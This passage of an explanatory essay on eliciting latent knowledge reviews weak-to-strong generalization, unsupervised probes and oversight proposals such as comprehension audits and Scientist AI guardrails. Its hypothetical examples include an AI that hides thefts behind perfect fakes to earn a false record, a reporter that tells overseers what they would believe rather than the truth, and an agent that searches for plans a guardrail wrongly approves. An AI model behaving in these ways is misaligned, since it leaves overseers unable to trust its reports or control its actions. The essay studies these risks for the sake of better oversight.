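Whether training usually produces the simulator is a question for experiments. The difficulty is that people can't mark a system's answers to questions beyond them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got round this at OpenAI by letting a small language model play the part of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, then used its imperfect answers to train a much larger model. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do. The result is the "performance gap recovered",

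PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the copy trained on correct answers 84 per cent, the student has closed 12 points of a 24-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that gave the same answers as its teacher, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as able as GPT-2. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 per cent of it. Of the three kinds of task, this is the closest to training a chatbot on human ratings.

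Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when its teacher disagreed. This raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the weakest teacher trained the strongest student. Training a chain of models, each slightly stronger than its teacher, improved the results for chess, but neither method worked on every task.

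The results on copied errors are the most relevant to the human simulator. Students copied some of their teachers' errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than they would have if they had ignored those errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more than enough capacity to copy them all. In a few cases, a student trained with the extra reward for confidence matched the truth better than the labels it had learned from.

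This does not contradict Theorem 5.1, even though the teachers' mistakes were at least partly predictable, because the students were not the best possible imitators. Burns and colleagues expect that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. They saw signs of this when the gap between teacher and student was large. The student's accuracy rose, then fell before the student had gone through the data once. The good results therefore depend partly on stopping training in time, and an overseer without the correct answers can't tell when that is.

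Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why the experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, large models have read a vast amount of human text, so they probably represent what a person would say very well, but they have had far less reason to learn how a particular small model goes wrong. Second, people already knew and had written about the correct answers in these tests, so the student had seen performance at that level before. There would be no such earlier examples of what the predictor knows about an unknown kind of theft.

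Later work supports the caution. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image test, the recovered share fell steadily as the teacher got weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how well a student can do and finds that they come mainly from the weak teacher and the training objective. It recommends against training the student for too long, for the reason Burns and colleagues found. It also proves that, under certain assumptions and by a suitable measure of error, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. So disagreement can be a good sign, but a user would have to know that the assumptions hold. Researchers still use the same set-up and measure, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

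### Training without any labels

If human labels teach a system to imitate people, one response is to avoid using them. This approach, called unsupervised elicitation, relies on the idea that a model's knowledge has a recognisable structure, because the answers to related questions have to be consistent with each other.

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which researchers proposed in 2022, is the best-known version. It takes a question and adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other. A probe reads the model's internal activity on each copy and gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the completed statement is true. Gradient descent trains the probe to lower

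(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Neither part uses labels. The first is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial, and the second is small if the probe is confident.

For the question "Is the diamond there?", asked about the vault on the night of the perfect fake, a probe that reads the truth might give p⁺ = 0.01 and p⁻ = 0.99, for a loss of 0.0001. A probe that reads what the owner will believe gives 0.99 and 0.01, with the same loss, because mistaken beliefs can be just as consistent as correct ones. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features also satisfy this test. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question that mentions a train and "no" to all the others, and its loss would be zero. In experiments, such methods often found the most prominent feature in the model's activity, which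 wasn't always knowledge.

By 2026 researchers had several more methods. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them, along with CCS, on the language model Llama 3.1. One method asks the model for answers and repeatedly feeds them back to it as examples. Another trains a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it to harder questions. Many of these methods do well on school mathematics problems under favourable conditions, but Canavan and colleagues tested them in conditions closer to those in which people would need them.

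The first tests used data in which something other than truth stood out. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even though the prompt plainly asked whether the statements were true. They also sorted online comments by how abusive they were when the task was to sort them by something else.

Next they made one answer rare, since an overseer often wants to detect failures that have few or no examples. The data were sequences of computer commands, of which 50, 99 or 100 per cent were harmless. Methods that used no labels did poorly even when half the sequences were harmful, partly because they picked up features such as length, and they often got worse as the share of harmful sequences fell.

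The last challenge included questions that the model couldn't settle. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions. A good method should give the opinions intermediate scores, but many methods were at least as confident about them as about the mathematics. One marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

The vault presents all of these difficulties. The owner's eventual belief is a prominent feature that differs from the truth, undetectable thefts are rare, and the predictor may not know the answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled questions. Both remedies sometimes helped. For example, combining probes avoided the political leaning in one data set but not the abusiveness in the other. No method reliably did well on all three challenges.

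The study doesn't settle the matter for current systems. It used models from 2024 and some artificial data, and it left out weak-to-strong training, any method that changes the model's own parameters, and models that deliberately interfere with the test. People want these methods for questions whose answers they don't have, so a method could fail in use without anyone noticing. This is the study's most worrying point, and it would apply to better methods too.

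### Reading the answer from inside the network

Theorem 5.2 applies to training strategies that depend only on what an agent does. It doesn't cover the penalties or probes, because they also depend on how the agent produces its answers and so can treat the translator and the simulator differently. Weak-to-strong training uses only the student's answers, so the theorem applies to it. It can produce an honest student only if gradient descent happens to favour honest students, as some of the results suggest it might.

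A probe can still fail even though the theorem does not cover it. If it is trained on cases that people have labelled, it is subject to the same ambiguity as the reporter. The predictor's activity may contain one feature that tracks whether the diamond is there and another that tracks whether the owner will think it is. These features agree in every labelled case, so a probe that reads the second will score as well as one that reads the first. The engineers would at least have two features to examine instead of one answer.

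A newer approach is to train a language model to interpret another model's internal activity. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained what they call activation oracles, which take this activity as input and explain it in ordinary language. Friedl and colleagues list them among the methods for predicting what a model believes. Users can ask an oracle any question without training a separate probe for it. But somebody has to supply correct answers for the oracle's training too. If these come from people's understanding of what the other model knows, the oracle could learn to describe what people would expect to find there. Friedl and colleagues recommend testing such methods on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge. These tests measure accuracy, but only on hidden knowledge that people already have.

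*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a different plan. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, which also created the vault example. The plan is to distinguish cases in which the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from those in which it forecasts that somebody will tamper with the cameras. Roughly, people would try to detect when the predictor forecasts a normal picture for an abnormal reason. They would only have to see that the reason had changed, not translate it. This too might be impossible in some cases. If no efficient procedure can tell the two kinds of reason apart, gradient descent can't find one, however well engineers design the reward for honesty.

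There is also an argument that all these proposals lead to one of two much larger projects. If people train a reporter to give true answers, they need to know the truth in more and more cases, so they have to do or automate the science that the predictor has outpaced. If they instead train it to report what the predictor represents, whether or not that is true, they need someone or something that can read a network's internal workings, so they have to automate interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. The second project requires less, because the owner doesn't need an independent theory of transistors to act on the news that the predictor expects a theft.

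The division is slightly too simple, because the penalties and the search for abnormal reasons use the network's structure without requiring anyone to interpret it fully. But it does show what a reporter should learn from. People could ask about particular parts of the predictor, rather than about the vault, and reward the answers that an interpretability expert would give after studying those parts. They could begin with small parts and work up to larger ones. They could also start early in the predictor's training, when it is simpler, and follow its concepts as they develop.

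For now, there is little expertise to imitate. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), researchers have found parts of language models that store specific facts, and Anthropic has extracted millions of features from one of its models, but turning internal representations into concepts that people understand is still difficult. An expert evaluator who consistently misreads some kind of feature would also be making mistakes that can be learned, and Theorem 5.1 suggests that a capable enough reporter would learn them too.

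Experts on networks have one advantage over experts on vaults because they can experiment freely. If they think they have found the predictor's representation of the diamond, they can alter it thousands of times and see which forecasts change, without risking a real diamond. Researchers similarly altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

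## What overseers can do when they cannot verify what a system knows

People may eventually learn what a predictor represents by experimenting on networks, but overseers have to decide what to permit before then. They can trust a system that has worked well so far, require that somebody understand it, keep some decisions for themselves, or restrict what the system does. None of these options requires full verification, so each can fail in ways that full verification wouldn't.

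### Trusting a good record

Judging a system by its results is cheap, because people only have to count successes and failures. But the count reveals little about rare disasters. If a system causes a disaster with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that n uses pass without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the vault's AI loses the diamond one night in a thousand, it still has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record after 1,000 nights, or nearly three years. An owner who wants 95 per cent confidence that the nightly risk is below p needs about 3/p clean nights, which is 3,000 for a risk of one in a thousand and three million for one in a million. Weather forecasters can build such a record because they make many forecasts, soon see what happened and can recover from most mistakes, but nobody can build one for a disaster that leaves no chance to recover.

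The owner also has to assume that the next plan will resemble the earlier ones, although a stronger AI may choose kinds of plan that nobody has tried. And the record may be false. Imagine that one AI stops 95 of 100 thieves and lets the owner see the five thefts, while another stops 90 and covers up ten thefts with perfect fakes. The second AI appears on camera to have succeeded all 100 times. An owner who relies on the recorded results will choose it, and a longer record won't correct the mistake.

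### How people rely on experts

People trust surgeons and pilots whose work they can't judge, but they don't go by results alone. Pilots and nuclear reactor operators, for example, have to pass exams. Trusting AI systems in the same way would require similar checks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such requirements apply to engineered systems whose principles people understand well, which isn't true of advanced AI. An examiner can test a trainee on reactor physics because somebody knows the right answers, but nobody could set the vault's AI an exam on physics that people haven't discovered.

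Overseers can also get a second opinion from another model. If two models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that both are wrong stays close to 5 per cent. Different models would help more, but developers train many of them on much the same text, so their mistakes may overlap too.

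Success is also weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Human experts have similar brains and learn in similar ways, so someone who handles the hard cases well can usually handle the easy ones. KataGo played Go far better than any professional but overlooked a threat that an amateur would see. People also know roughly what surgeons want, and can take away their licences. Hardwig's principle, that we can rely on someone who has good reasons for a belief, works for surgeons partly because people have had a long time to learn when to trust them.

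### Requiring people to understand

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed examining the people who build AI systems. They expect the sheer volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is beyond an expert's understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. A "comprehension audit" would work like this:

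1. Independent auditors follow a developer's research and choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because there are signs that nobody reviewed them carefully.
2. They study the code and records, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up.
3. The team answers questions for up to about 90 minutes, as in the oral defence of a thesis. Its members can use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers.
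4. The auditors judge what the team understood when it approved the work, and give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

Each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process must have at least one team member who understands it thoroughly. The team also needs to be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows.

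A failed audit stops development of the audited work and the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place while they do. Managers may not punish individuals for a failed audit, because fear of punishment would give people more reason to cheat.

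The formula for clean nights at the vault also gives the number of audits needed. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take about 150 hours of the developer's staff time, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company. Researchers would probably spend even more time understanding work they would otherwise have accepted unread.

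Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public software projects to find out whether human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. But the median regular contributor also submitted 183 per cent more code, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This fits the worry about the volume of code better than the idea that reviewers have stopped caring. Public projects may differ from the private work of the leading companies.

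Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Auditors might be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access, and competition could lead companies to weaken the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, but neither has agreed to tests of what its staff understand.

Even a strict audit would not address the problem of latent knowledge, because it does not require people to explain what happens inside the model. The vault's engineers could describe their training code in full and pass the audit without knowing that the predictor predicts a theft. Audits can reveal when people are ignorant because they haven't looked, which may be the more common kind of ignorance at present.

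European law contains a looser requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations and can override or stop them. As Bodkin and colleagues note, it doesn't specify clearly how much understanding is enough. An overseer might satisfy it by knowing that a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, without being able to tell which ones. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

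### Keeping the decisions

People could concentrate on what a machine is supposed to achieve instead of trying to follow everything it does. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that write software faster or better than the engineers responsible for it. People approve the project's main decisions and its "contracts", which set out how the parts of the software exchange information. Agents write the code, and automatic checks compare every change with the approved decisions and contracts.

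For example, a software team might decide not to store prices on users' devices, and record why. Months later, somebody asks an agent to make the program faster, and the agent does this by storing prices on users' devices. The new code passes its tests, and a reviewer who didn't know about the decision would probably approve it. Checking the change against the record reveals the contradiction, and a person then rejects the change or replaces the old decision.

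Gholinejad uses a simple model to argue that reading the code can't keep up. Agents make r changes a day, each of which relies on k recorded facts, and each fact is out of date with probability s. People can review c changes a day, and they catch a change that relies on outdated facts with probability d. Once r is at least as large as c, the number of such changes that escape each day is

r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − dc/r).

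Suppose each change an agent makes relies on five facts, and each fact independently has a 5 per cent chance of being outdated. People can review 100 changes a day, and they catch 80 per cent of the changes they review that rely on an outdated fact. If the agents make 100 changes a day, about 5 that rely on an outdated fact go undetected. If they make 1,000, about 208 do. An automatic check that examined all 1,000 and caught 90 per cent of such changes would miss about 23. These numbers are only illustrative, and a change that relies on an outdated fact isn't always wrong.

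Gholinejad also claims that more capable agents don't have to be given more authority. Even if an agent can predict the results of a decision more accurately than the engineers can, he argues, people should make the decision because the project's owners answer for the costs and risks. As agents improve, he would leave the same decisions to people and make it easier for them to decide. He labels this an opinion, and it is a reasonable one about who has the right to decide. A patient can refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more about it, but the patient relies on the surgeon to describe the risks honestly. If people can't find out what a specification will lead to, their authority to approve it is little more than nominal.

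The approach takes little human time if decisions are much rarer than changes. Gholinejad acknowledges that warnings about outdated records might still increase as fast as the changes. He has not measured whether his tool helps, and he didn't use its checks while developing it. He also leaves open whether automatic checks would still work against a more capable agent that argued persuasively for its changes.

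The difficulty in the vault example is different, because the owner fully understands the specification "Keep the diamond in the vault" and has every right to set it, but can't tell whether a given plan meets it.

### Asking only simple questions

The owner could manage without understanding the AI's plan if the AI reliably answered one plain question about it. In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues argue that such "narrow" questions may be enough to use powerful AI safely. A narrow question is one that the person asking already understands and whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening.

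The most important narrow questions are about why things look normal. If a camera shows healthy people living ordinary lives, the obvious explanation is that they really are. But the camera might be pointing at a film, the people might be actors, or somebody might have kidnapped the real people and replaced them with doubles. The AI would only have to report that the obvious explanation was false, without explaining what had happened, which might involve technology that people don't understand.

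Harder questions, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally, would wait for people who had had longer to think. Christiano and colleagues suggest reaching those people through a chain of delegation:

1. A person asks narrow questions about the people they might be tomorrow under different plans, and picks the one they would most trust to take over. Someone who has eaten and is safe is a better choice than someone who has missed a meal. The person can also pick somebody else entirely.
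2. The AI predicts whom that successor would pick, then whom the next one would pick, and so on for a long time.
3. The AI chooses what to do now by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like the result.

No AI could predict the last person's opinions in any detail. Christiano and colleagues think it could still do well by keeping people safe and gathering resources for them to use once they know what they want. They assume that keeping people safe in the meantime is relatively easy, that people are content for AI systems mostly to wait, and that everyone in the chain reasons sensibly. Small errors could add up. If each daily handover had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving good judgement, the chain would have a 69 per cent chance of preserving it for a year. They reply that people already take this risk, because what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow.

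Narrow questions can also miss subtle manipulation. Suppose somebody designs a ten-second advert that leads a person who sees it to decide, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, without ever noticing anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing all the adverts that the person would have been equally happy to see. If only one of them leads to the paperclips, the AI should give that outcome little weight.

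But the usual outcome isn't always the right one. If most mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, this method would treat sanity as the suspicious exception. The AI would also need a rule that favours conditions close to the ones people are used to.

This plan requires people to understand much less than a comprehension audit does, but it works only if the answers are honest. Christiano and colleagues present it as a reason to look for a way to get honest answers, not as a substitute for one.

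### Predicting without acting

An AI that pursued no goals would have no reason to lie to achieve them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would reward the system for explaining what people do and say, whereas a language model learns to imitate it.

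Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast that a candidate will lose may discourage their supporters from voting. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect. They would also train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, so that it couldn't score better by influencing the events it predicts.

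"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes using Scientist AI for research, including research on how to build more capable systems safely, and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit. People would have to set that limit and give up some of the convenience of systems that act for themselves.

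Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI "trustworthy and safe by design". But Friedl and colleagues say that their results, including the impossibility theorem, also apply to systems that aren't agents, and they name Scientist AI as an example. The predictor in the vault doesn't act either, and the human simulator can mislead people without having a goal, because it only has to predict what they would conclude.

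Bengio and colleagues could reply that their training objective has a single best solution, which the system approaches as it gets more computing power. The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable system over another. It therefore wouldn't apply to an objective whose single best solution gave honest answers about unobserved facts. However, fitting the data perfectly doesn't guarantee such answers. In the example of the rainy towns, the two forecasters made identical predictions, although only one of them believed in weather fronts.

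A guardrail also has to withstand agents that search for plans it will accept. If it wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that get through. Even if the guardrail is very accurate on average, the plan that finally runs could be one of its mistakes.

### Slowing down

If none of these responses is good enough yet, developers could limit how capable their models become until oversight improves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI progress was speeding up drastically, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build their successors. Bodkin and colleagues report that he proposed checkpoints based on what models can do. In *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project suggested limiting the computing power that companies use to make models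 more capable, and requiring companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. The delay would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that when a possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, people should assess the risk carefully before taking it. Christiano and colleagues worry that there may be little time between when models become capable enough to test oversight methods on and when people urgently need those methods to work. Slowing down during that period would make it longer.

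The same reasoning counts against slowing down too early, because researchers can't learn from weak models how oversight would fail with strong ones. A delay would also postpone benefits such as faster medical research. A careless developer might overtake a careful one that slowed down alone, which is why Christiano and colleagues want a method for getting honest answers to add very little to the cost of training. A national law could bind every developer in one country but not their foreign competitors.

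A law would also have to specify when to slow down. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective limit for it. One said that the more concrete a limit was, the less it related to the danger people worried about.

Slowing agents' work and slowing the growth of their capabilities would address different problems. If agents made only as many changes as people could read, Gholinejad's problem of volume would largely disappear, but so would much of the benefit of using fast agents. An overseer still couldn't check a single plan that nobody understands. To prevent such plans, developers would have to limit how capable their systems become until somebody found a reliable way to check them.
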